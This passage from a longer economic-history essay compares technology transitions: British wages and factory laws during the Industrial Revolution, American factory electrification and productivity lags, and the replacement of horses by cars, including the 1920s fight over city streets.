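Allen's explanation is that Britain was short of capital. New machines and growing towns needed mills, houses and docks, and employers could not easily replace capital with extra labour. The return on capital therefore rose, from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% by the middle of the 19th, and profits took a larger share of national income. Capitalists saved and invested part of those profits. By mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

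When Allen ran a model of this process without population growth, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many additional workers. But population growth alone was not enough to cause a pause, since it continued after 1860 while wages rose. The model reproduces the timing of the shift fairly well. This is better evidence for the model than its match with the level of output, because Allen chose its rates of technical progress to fit that level.

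Economic historians disagree about the size of the pause. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated Allen's figure of 46% for growth in output per worker and got 39%. Estimates of real wage growth over the same 60 years vary much more. Charles Feinstein's index, which Allen quoted, gives 12%. Adjusting the same money wages with Allen's own price index gives 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf found 35%, and Gregory Clark found 46.5%, which would mean wages grew faster than output per worker.

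Much of the disagreement with Clark is about prices. Allen argues that Clark's optimistic result comes from a new consumer price index that improves some parts of Feinstein's and makes others worse. Even with Clark's figures, Allen still finds a pause, though a weaker one. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf, but disagrees with Allen about what the pause meant for workers' share of national income:

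Labour's share = (w/p) / (Y/L)

Here w is the average money wage, p is the price level of everything Britain produced, Y is real output and L is the number of workers. Allen had to use the cost of living for p because there were no good yearly figures for British output prices yet. Output prices and the cost of living moved differently because cotton cloth, much of it exported, became far cheaper, while workers spent most of their wages on food and rent. Employers' wage bills could therefore keep up with the value of output even though the amount workers could buy with their wages grew more slowly.

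Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8% of national income in 1800 and calculates that it rose to 59.2% in 1840. Using workers' living costs in the same formula would give about 51% for 1840, so whether the share rose or fell depends on the price index. On Crafts's figures, profits grew mainly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 21.8% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

Crafts's correction is persuasive on shares, but it does not show that the period was good for workers. By Crafts's preferred measure, the average worker's purchasing power rose by only about 12% between 1770 and 1820. Crafts considers this a reasonable result, because in earlier centuries such fast population growth would probably have cut real wages by about a quarter.

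### The handloom weavers

Some trades fared differently from the national average, and the best-documented losers were the cotton weavers who worked at home on handlooms. Mechanisation made them prosperous at first. Spinning mills produced so much cheap yarn that merchants competed for weavers, and the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 184,000 in 1806. In the wage series that Crafts cites, their weekly earnings rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805.

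Handloom weavers' high earnings also helped to bring about the power loom. Edmund Cartwright patented one in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without making it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded in the early 1800s, although his loom passed the shuttle across the cloth only 35 times a minute on average and a good handloom weaver managed 65. It was still profitable because mills ran longer hours, hired women at lower wages, and used a new machine to prepare the yarn. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that such a loom needed to make 33 passes a minute to compete with handlooms at the weavers' high wages. Had weavers earned what they did before the boom, it would have needed about 70, which looms did not reach until around 1820.

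The Irish linen industry supports this argument. Weavers in Ulster still worked by hand in the 1840s, although similar power looms had taken over the cotton trade in Britain. Irish labour was too cheap to be worth replacing. After the famine of the 1840s reduced the workforce and wages rose, Ulster's manufacturers began to install power looms.

English cotton weavers' earnings fell long before their trade disappeared. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that weavers earned 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income could buy. The average across the four fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds in the early 1820s.

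The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson connect with this collapse, cannot explain all of it. Allen estimates that power looms wove about 1% of Britain's cotton cloth in 1812 and 10% in 1820, by which time weavers had already lost more than half their earnings. Overcrowding probably mattered more at first. The local history site Cottontown describes how high pay drew people into weaving the simplest cloths, after which middlemen undercut one another and paid weavers less as a result. War and the slump that followed also disrupted trade. The power loom then prevented earnings from recovering.

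| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

These figures, from Allen, are partly estimates based on the amount of yarn woven. They show that the number of weavers kept growing for years after pay began to fall, and stayed near its peak into the 1830s. The trade then took about another 30 years to disappear.

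People kept taking up handloom weaving because the simpler kinds were easy to learn and needed little money, and because there were few other jobs. Cotton mills employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, many of them women and children. A family could also weave together at home and choose its own hours. Many people associated mills with workhouses and harsh discipline. Some weavers stayed for those reasons even after mill work paid better. By 1840 the young were leaving. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, quotes W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner on a government inquiry, as finding that the old weavers, who had stayed on "in hope of better times," most deserved pity.

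In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He changed his position in 1821, when he added a chapter to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* conceding that machinery could hurt workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress was a likely reason for the change, though no document proves it.

### Luddism and the removal of old protections

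Textile workers first asked Parliament to enforce existing laws. Wool finishers cited a Tudor statute against a machine called the gig mill, and others cited rules requiring apprenticeships. Parliament repealed the old woollen laws in 1809. It rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers in 1808, ended magistrates' power to set wages in 1813, and abolished compulsory apprenticeship in 1814.

The Luddites, who claimed to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811. They were stocking knitters who objected mainly to employers using wide knitting frames and untrained workers to make cheap, shoddy stockings. The movement spread to Yorkshire, where wool finishers attacked shearing machines, and to Lancashire and Cheshire, where crowds attacked mills with power looms. The government sent about 12,000 troops. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital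 crime in 1812, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

Repression broke up the movement but did not end the grievance. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many from weaving districts, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and troops attacked the crowd in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. In April 1826 weavers in east Lancashire destroyed more than 1,000 power looms within a few days. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* places this rising in the depression of 1825 to 1827, which hit the cotton trade particularly hard. Machine-breaking may have delayed individual mills, but the number of power looms still rose sevenfold between 1820 and 1832.

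### Factory laws on paper and in practice

Parliament began to regulate mills in 1802, while it was still dismantling the older rules. The new laws mainly protected children and, later, women.

| Act | Main rules | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Twelve-hour day and no night work for apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | Unpaid visitors chosen by local magistrates |
| 1819 | No children under 9 in cotton mills; twelve-hour day for those under 16 | Magistrates, if somebody complained |
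| 1833 | No children under 9 in most textile mills; nine-hour day up to age 12 and twelve-hour day for ages 13 to 17 | Four paid government inspectors |
| 1844 | Twelve-hour day for women; shorter day for children; guards on dangerous machinery | Inspectors, helped by doctors who certified children's ages |
| 1847 | Ten-hour day for women and for ages 13 to 17, from 1848 | Inspectors, though employers found a way around it until 1850 |

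The 1802 act had little effect. Few of the visitors meant to inspect mills did so, and the act was aimed at orphans and other poor children whom parishes sent to remote water-powered mills. As steam allowed more mills to open in towns, owners hired children who lived with their parents, and the act's limits on hours did not cover them.

Paid inspectors made factory law more effective from 1833, although four men had to cover about 3,000 mills. Children's ages were hard to prove because the state did not register births in England and Wales until 1837. Some magistrates were mill owners, and fines were often small. But the inspectors prosecuted employers, and in regular reports they told Parliament which loopholes employers were using. After the Ten Hours Act of 1847, for example, some owners worked people in relays, so that an inspector could not tell how long anyone had worked. A court accepted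 this practice in 1850, and Parliament responded that year by fixing the hours between which women and young people could work.

Union law was also enforced unevenly. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned workers from joining together to raise wages. The 1800 act also banned employers from agreeing to cut wages, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that the government did not enforce the law against employers. Parliament repealed the acts in 1824 and a year later restricted what strikers could do. Unions were now legal, but in 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to be transported to Australia for swearing a secret oath when they formed one. Workers could also go to prison for leaving a job before their contract ended. Parliament gave unions' funds firm legal protection in 1871, and in 1875 it legalised peaceful picketing and largely ended imprisonment for breach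 of contract.

Towns waited just as long for laws that required sanitation. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of the city 33 privies served 7,095 people. The Public Health Act of 1848 allowed towns to set up local health boards, but the central government could impose one only where the death rate was very high. Many places did little. Acts of 1866, 1872 and 1875 turned these powers into duties and gave every district a health authority responsible for drains, water and refuse.

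### Why wages recovered

Acemoglu and Johnson credit the recovery to two changes that became widespread after about 1850. First, railways, engineering and larger businesses created jobs in repair, design and clerical work, where extra workers were valuable. This mattered because what an employer will pay depends on how much one more worker adds to output, and a machine can raise average output while making an extra worker less useful. Second, workers gained power. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, but wider voting rights and stronger unions later helped workers claim a share of the gains.

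Allen argues that once enough capital had accumulated, rising productivity raised wages, an explanation that does not depend on unions or votes. Crafts puts more weight on slow productivity growth, which left little room for higher pay before 1830.

The timing favours growth over workers' political power as the explanation for rising average pay. By Crafts's figures, workers' purchasing power rose by about 17% between 1840 and 1850, when unions were weak and most working men could not vote. Large numbers of urban working men gained the vote only in 1867. The repeal of the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, may have helped from 1846 by making food cheaper, though Allen considers this a minor cause. New kinds of work also fit the dates better than political power does, and may have appeared earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. Crafts cites estimates that lower-middle-class families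 rose from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

Who held power explains more about working conditions than about average pay. Wage figures do not record shorter working days or fenced machinery, which markets had not reliably provided. Even so, workers won the early Factory Acts without needing the vote, by campaigning with the help of clergymen and landowners, some of whom disliked the mill owners.

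### The five dates

| Date | Steam power | Power-loom weaving |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1776, for Watt's engine | About 1803 |
| Adoption by half | Soon after 1830, by share of installed power | About 1831, by share of cotton cloth |
| First general rule | 1802, for mills | 1802, for mills |
| First enforced rule | 1833, for mills | 1833, for mills |
| Old system at a tenth of its peak | Not by 1907 | Mid-1850s, by number of handloom weavers |

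The institutional lag is 57 years from Watt's engine and about 30 from the power loom. The power loom figure is misleadingly short because Parliament wrote the first factory laws with spinning mills in mind. The fairest figure for the factory as a whole is 62 years, counted from Arkwright's mill at Cromford.

On an X-curve, the line for cottage textiles would fall well before the line for new institutions rose. Women lost their income from spinning at home in the late 18th century. By 1820 the old rules on wages and apprenticeships had gone, and weaving no longer paid a decent living. Effective factory inspection did not begin until the 1830s, and secure unions and compulsory sanitation came only in the 1870s. Nobody planned a phase-out that might have compensated the weavers or kept newcomers out of the trade. Water power would need a different curve, because it kept growing for a century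 after Watt's patent and had lost less than a quarter of its 1870 capacity by 1907.

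## Electric power in American factories, 1880s to 1930

A mill owner who replaced a water wheel with a steam engine could keep the shafts and belts that carried power to the looms. American manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883, and at first the change looked similar. Output per hour of work grew slowly until after the First World War, even though motors by then supplied half the power that drove factory machines. The large gains came once owners designed factories around electricity, with a motor on each machine.

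### From one engine to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that was the wrong order for the work. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

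The first electric factories kept all of this and changed only what turned the shafts. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found electric motors in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill now got cheap power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed. Small workshops had another reason to switch. Small steam engines burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while the largest burned as little as 1.5, so a print shop could often save money by buying electricity, but a big plant did better with its own engine.

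In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 shops. With this arrangement, called group drive, a foreman could stop one group while the others ran, and owners could put related machines together. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so this saving barely affected the total.

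The last step, unit drive, put a motor on every machine. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it except for the largest machines. Machines in a group rarely needed full power at the same moment, so they could share a modest motor. With unit drive, each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's peak load, so the total motor capacity needed was often five to seven times as great.

Unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, was worth the expense because it removed the remaining shafts. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the product changed. Cranes could travel through space that belts had blocked, and skylights could light the floor. A fault stopped one machine instead of a whole group. Wires also carried power over long distances with little loss, so there was less reason to stack floors close to an engine. *General Purpose Technologies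 and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) connects unit drive with single-storey plants in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. These buildings could be lighter and cheaper because they did not have to support heavy shafts.

Engineers knew about these advantages long before most factories had them. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. But toolmakers still built most machines for belts and pulleys, few owners would scrap a working plant, and many factories could not yet buy cheap electricity. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57%, using large steam turbines that individual factories could rarely afford. Unit drive became the most common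 method only in the 1920s, when high investment gave many firms the chance to build new plants.

### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's earlier report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, compiles the figures for power and productivity. The productivity figures are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Steam engines' share | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
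|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by a little over 1% a year in each of the first two decades and by 5.6% a year in the third. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for 40 years, began to rise. David and Wright use total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most.

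Unit drive can't explain the whole surge. Total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by 76% over the decade. Even if every factory had switched to unit drive in those ten years and gained the 30% that Crocker reported, productivity would have risen by only 30%. Factories designed for electricity from the start may have gained more than Crocker's early examples, but something else probably contributed too.

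The other main cause David and Wright give is the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages relative to general prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep them. Ford's assembly line also spread in these years. British factories had electrified about as far as American ones by the end of the 1930s, but total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from an annual 0.6% before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937.

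### Solow's paradox and David's reply

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies were buying more and more computers, yet productivity was growing far more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. Some economists thought the statistics missed the gains, while others thought enthusiasts had oversold the computer.

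Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, thought the gains from computers were still to come. In *Computer and Dynamo* and a shorter 1990 article, he compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. Someone in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about electric power. Edison had opened his first generating stations almost 20 years earlier, but electric motors still provided only about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* repeats David's figure that 3% of homes had electric light.

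Part of David's argument is arithmetic. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a fraction s, and factories use it for a share D of their output. If the old cost is 1, the average cost is 1 − sD. If D follows a logistic curve with growth rate b, productivity grows at the rate

g = sbD(1 − D) / (1 − sD)

The numerator is largest when D is one half, but the denominator keeps shrinking as D rises, so productivity growth peaks slightly after the halfway point. For a method that cuts costs by a quarter, growth peaks at about 54% adoption, and at 5% adoption it is only a sixth of its peak rate. Motors passed the halfway point just before the surge of the 1920s. In 1985, computers and related office machines provided only about 5% of the services of American business equipment.

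*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) compares personal computers to group drive, because companies added them to existing mainframes without changing how people worked. Computers also brought early benefits that output statistics record poorly, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour.

The economist Jack Triplett argued that the comparison failed because computers had become cheaper much faster than electricity ever did. David replied with estimates that the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, while the real price of electricity fell by 6.8% a year in the decade after 1902 and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Triplett thought such estimates understated the fall in computer prices. Even if Triplett was right, offices would still have needed to be redesigned, and this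 need is the stronger part of David's case.

Productivity growth recovered between 1995 and 2004, when output per hour in American business rose by roughly 3% a year, about twice the rate of the previous two decades. Makers of computers and chips accounted for part of the revival, and heavy users such as retailers and wholesalers for another part. Growth then fell back to about 1.5% a year until 2019. ITIF's *US Manufacturing Labor Productivity Growth Has Stagnated* (2026) reports that the slowdown after 2005 was especially sharp in manufacturing.

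David was therefore right that it was too early to give up on computers in 1990, but the revival in productivity growth lasted only about a decade, while the faster growth that began with factory electrification continued, with interruptions, into the 1970s. David had warned against using the dynamo as a forecast, since similar figures in two periods could be a coincidence, but writers now use the dynamo to predict that AI will be slow to raise productivity.

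### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later proposed a related explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new general-purpose technology requires a lot of spending on training, redesign and new procedures. Statisticians count the hours people spend on this work but often miss the value of what it produces. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the new procedures raise output but are not counted as capital.

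Imagine a factory with 100 workers, ten of whom spend the second year planning a better layout.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers planning the layout | Goods made | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1,020 | 10.2 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year, but this measure leaves out the layout the planners have produced. If the layout is worth as much as 100 goods, total output is still 1,000 and productivity has not changed. In the third year the layout adds 20 goods, which may be only the normal yearly return on an asset worth 100, yet measured productivity rises 13% from the year before. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

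Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would make the level of American total factor productivity 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. They inferred the investment partly from companies' stock-market values, which also rise and fall for other reasons. The J-curve could also explain some of the 1920s surge, because the capital figures for that period include buildings, machines and inventories but not plans or training.

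### Faster gains in the factories, mixed results for workers

Newer research casts doubt on how long individual factories had to wait for productivity gains from electricity. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) used data on industries in each American county from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that had used a lot of energy before electrification with those that had used little, both near early hydroelectric plants and farther away. The study found that electricity raised labour productivity quickly, that the gains lasted, and that investment and organisational changes also came soon after electrification.

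This contradicts the idea that factories needed decades to learn how to use motors, but it is consistent with the national figures. If 5% of factories raise their output by 30%, the total rises by only 1.5%. The national delay may have happened more because few factories had cheap power and suitable buildings than because those that did were slow to learn. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* reaches a similar conclusion for North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Factories that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not, and Damron attributes delays partly to the need for better transmission lines and financial markets.

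Workers in the North Carolina factories earned more on average after electrification, but skilled workers gained more than others and labour's share of income fell. Rowena Gray's *Taking Technology to Task* (2013) found that electrification increased demand for clerical and planning skills across the United States and reduced demand for workers in jobs that relied on manual dexterity, many of which had paid middling wages.

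Fiszbein and colleagues found that the effect on jobs depended on the size of an industry's firms. Productivity rose without additional employment where firms were already large, while both output and employment grew where firms were small. In manufacturing as a whole, Devine's figures imply that output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929 while hours of work fell by about 5%. Electrification did not cause mass unemployment in the 1920s, but factories no longer took on more labour as they grew.

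### Rules for power companies, wiring and farms

Cities were the first to regulate electricity, by deciding which companies could run wires along their streets. Massachusetts placed electric lighting companies under a state board in 1887. In 1907, New York and Wisconsin introduced stronger state commissions that could control a power company's rates and service. In return, the company usually got protection from competitors. Most states had similar commissions by 1920.

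The power industry had asked for state regulation. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main power company, called for it in 1898, partly to avoid competition and city ownership. David and Wright argue that escaping local control helped utilities attract investors and build regional networks, whose cheaper power sped up factory electrification. It is doubtful that the state commissions themselves lowered prices. In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states with and without commissions and found no clear effect on rates.

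Wiring rules came from insurers, who had to pay for fires, and from engineers. By 1895 the two groups were using several conflicting codes in the United States, and in 1897 they agreed on a single National Electrical Code. The code was not a law, but insurers could refuse to cover a building that violated it, and many cities later made it compulsory. Some factory owners also got lower fire insurance premiums after installing group drive, because they no longer needed holes in the floors for belts.

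Commissions and codes did little for people the power companies did not want to serve. In the mid-1930s most city homes had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did, because long rural lines had few customers to pay for them. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines. By 1941 about a third of farms had power. Congress also passed a law in 1935 to break up many of the holding companies that controlled local utilities, after Insull's collapsed and ruined many small investors.

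### The five dates

| Date | Factory electrification |
|---|---|
| First commercial use | About 1883 |
| Adoption by half | About 1918, by share of factory drive |
| First general rule | 1887, for lighting companies in Massachusetts |
| First enforced rule | By 1907, for power companies |
| Old system at a tenth of its peak | 1939, by steam engines' share of factory drive |

The institutional lag is at most 24 years, less than half the 57 years from Watt's engine to effective factory inspection. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the British inspectors protected workers inside mills, while the American commissions regulated the companies that sold power to factories.

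The last date also depends on the measure. Steam engines' share of the power driving factory machinery fell from 81% in 1899 to 8% in 1939, but their total horsepower in 1939 was about a third of its 1909 level. Steam power had largely moved to power stations, where turbines generated electricity.

On an X-curve, the two lines cross at about the end of the First World War. Early motors belong on both lines, because replacing a steam engine with a motor was an experiment with electricity and also an optimisation that kept the shafts and belts in use. Institutionalisation started early, as state commissions were in place before motors supplied a quarter of the power that drove factory machinery. There was little chaos, since the owners of the old factories could buy motors themselves. No government ordered a phase-out, and most owners gave up line shafts when they replaced a building or its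 machines. A shoe factory in Maine was still using them in 1962.

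## From horses to motor vehicles in the United States, 1890s to 1970s

Factory owners could install electric motors without asking anyone else, but motorists needed streets that pedestrians, playing children, peddlers, trams and horses already used. Cars replaced horses on American roads in about 30 years, and cities changed their traffic rules nearly as quickly. Congress did not order safety standards for the cars themselves until 1966, by which time traffic accidents had killed about 1.5 million Americans.

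### Trams, bicycles and the first cars

Frank Geels, the Dutch researcher who gave the multi-level perspective its standard form, applied it to this change in *The Dynamics of Transitions in Socio-technical Systems* (2005). The study starts around 1860 because the horse-based system was under pressure well before anyone built a practical car. Immigration and factory work made cities larger, and many people lived too far from their jobs to walk. Horse trams were slow and expensive. A horse could pull one for only a few hours a day, so companies had to feed and stable several horses for each tram. In 1872 an outbreak of horse flu disrupted transport and deliveries in many cities for weeks.

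Manure was another problem. *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures* (Grübler, 1990) cites an estimate that a horse left about 1,000 grams of dung and urine for every mile it travelled. American exhaust standards in 1980 allowed a car to emit about 5 grams a mile. Horse waste and exhaust do different kinds of harm, but in 1900 the car looked like a way to clean up the city.

Tram companies were the first to replace their horses, with electric trams. Frank Sprague's electric line opened in Richmond, Virginia, in 1888, and by 1902 about 97% of American street railway track was electric. The new trams got people used to fast, powered vehicles in the street and let more families move to suburbs. The bicycle craze of the 1890s gave people a taste for travelling alone at any hour. Cyclists' clubs campaigned for smoother roads, and bicycle makers learned to mass-produce parts that cars would also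 need, such as ball bearings and air-filled tyres. Grübler reports that by 1904 the country had 154,000 miles of surfaced road, mostly gravel, but only 55,000 cars.

The first cars cost too much and broke down too often to compete with a working horse. Rich people bought them for racing, touring and showing off in city parks. A New York company ran electric taxis from 1897, and doctors, who could be called out at any moment, were among the first to use cars for work. It was unclear which kind of engine would win. American factories made about 4,200 cars in 1900, and fewer than a quarter ran on gasoline. Touring gave gasoline cars an advantage, because electric cars could not go far between charges.

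Ford's Model T, introduced in 1908, spread car use beyond these niches. It sat high enough for rutted country roads, and farmers could repair it themselves. Ford cut the price from $850 at launch to $290 in 1926, largely by building the cars on a moving assembly line from 1913.

Geels's study explains well why the car had an easier start than it would have had in 1870. It is less successful at showing that the car's success was inevitable, because an observer in 1902 could have used the same evidence to predict a future of electric trams and bicycles.

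### How fast cars replaced horses

*The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) treats horses and cars as competitors for the same job and fits a logistic curve to the cars' share. It counts only horses kept off farms, mostly for transport. Cars made up 1% of the combined total shortly after 1900, half in 1917 and nearly all by 1930. Building on this analysis, Grübler puts the halfway point in 1916 and finds that cars took 12.3 years to rise from 10% to 90%, almost three times as long as hybrid corn took in Iowa.

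The table uses federal counts, except that the 1930 figure for horses off farms is from Nakicenovic and includes mules.

| Year | Cars registered | Horses off farms | Horses and mules on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | 2.9 million | 22 million |
| 1910 | 458,000 | 3.2 million | 24 million |
| 1920 | 8.1 million | 1.7 million | 25 million |
| 1930 | 23 million | 0.3 million | 19 million |
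| 1940 | 27 million | – | 15 million |
| 1950 | 40 million | – | 8 million |

The number of non-farm horses was still growing in 1910, years after trams had stopped using them, because businesses needed horses to haul goods. Goods transport was also slow to change in Britain. Grübler calculates that motor buses took about 8 years to rise from a 10% share to 90%, while private passenger vehicles took 16 and trucks 22.5.

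Buggy makers lost their market before horses left the roads. Cars' share of new road vehicles passed half in 1914 and reached nearly 100% by 1924, but people kept using the buggies they already had. It is uncertain how quickly the last city horses disappeared. In the mid-1920s, Time magazine allowed for 1.8 million city horses, which is hard to reconcile with Nakicenovic's figure of 0.3 million for 1930 unless the number fell sharply within a few years.

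Replacing horses also accounts for only a small part of the growth in car numbers. At most about 4 million horses left the roads, and by 1930 there were 23 million cars. Between 1910 and 1930, the combined number of horses and cars in the table grew by more than 9% a year, although Nakicenovic argues that it grew at a steady 4.2% a year from 1850. People must have used many of the new cars for journeys they had previously made by tram, by train or on foot, or had not made at all.

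### The trades and farms that served horses

Some carriage makers started making cars. William Durant, who ran a large carriage company in Flint, Michigan, founded General Motors in 1908, and Studebaker switched from wagons to cars. Many smaller carriage shops closed. Blacksmiths lost much of their horseshoeing work, though some turned their forges into garages.

Driving jobs increased, at least in Germany. Grübler reports that the country had about 195,000 coachmen and 5,000 car and truck drivers in 1908. By 1933 it had 110,000 coachmen and more than 200,000 drivers, so the total had risen by over half. The figures do not show how many former coachmen learned to drive.

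American farmers lost a market for feed as motor vehicles replaced horses. In the 1910s about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, some 90 million acres, grew feed for horses and mules. City stables stopped buying hay and oats, and farmers who bought tractors could grow food on land that had fed their own horses. The extra crops added to the surpluses that kept farm prices low in the 1920s and 1930s. The U.S. Census Bureau's *1930 Census of Agriculture* included a separate study of the causes and effects of the decline in horses.

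Horses lasted about a generation longer on farms than in cities. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that farmers had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, when tractors outnumbered horses and mules. USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products* reports that about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms by 1959.

### The fight over the street

In 1910 most Americans, including many motorists, thought streets were not for fast driving and anyone who drove faster than a horse was to blame for the consequences. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how this view declined over the next 20 years. At first the law favoured pedestrians. The median state speed limit in cities was 10 miles an hour in 1906, and judges and juries usually sided with people on foot.

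Probably well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Half of these were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. City safety campaigns held parades that depicted cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to dead children.

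In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a rule requiring every car to have a device that would shut off its engine at 25 miles an hour. The rule would have removed much of the reason to buy a car. Local car businesses paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. Norton argues that the threat of the rule led the industry to fight for a different idea of the street, in which pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

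The word "jaywalker" helped spread this idea. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Motorists were using the word against pedestrians by 1909, but few people knew it until motor clubs and safety councils promoted it. In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, gave people who crossed in the wrong place cards explaining that they were jaywalking. At a New York safety parade a few years later, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. In 1925, children in Detroit put a twelve-year-old on trial for jaywalking and sentenced the child to wash blackboards for a week.

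Car makers also tried to influence newspaper coverage. Their trade association ran a national service in which reporters filled in forms about accidents and received statistics and safety advice in return. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, the manufacturer behind the plan, announced that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic judge had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90% of accidents, and suspected that the industry was behind this.

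Rules alone had not kept people off the road. In Kansas City, women hit policemen who tried to do so with their parasols. Los Angeles had more success with a new traffic code in 1925, which confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks. Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, wrote the code for a commission dominated by car interests. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations explained the rules every night. Police then blew whistles at offenders, and bystanders' laughter was more effective than fines at sending them back to the kerb. Other cities copied the code with help from the car industry and the US Department of Commerce.

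Norton has strong evidence of what the industry wanted and did, but weaker evidence of how many minds it changed. Cars were dangerous enough to keep people out of the street without any publicity. Ownership was also spreading so fast that about half of American families had a car by the mid-1920s, and many of the voters, judges and journalists who had to choose between drivers and pedestrians were drivers themselves. The industry's campaigns probably sped up a change that growing car ownership would have brought anyway, though without them speeds might have been lower or pedestrians better protected.

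Car owners gained speed and freedom, and farm families gained easier access to shops, doctors and schools. Children lost a place to play. People who could not drive or afford a car lost more as tram lines closed and shops moved to the suburbs. From the late 1950s to the 1970s, federal highway building forced about a million people from their homes, many of them in poor and Black neighbourhoods.

### Rules for drivers came before rules for cars

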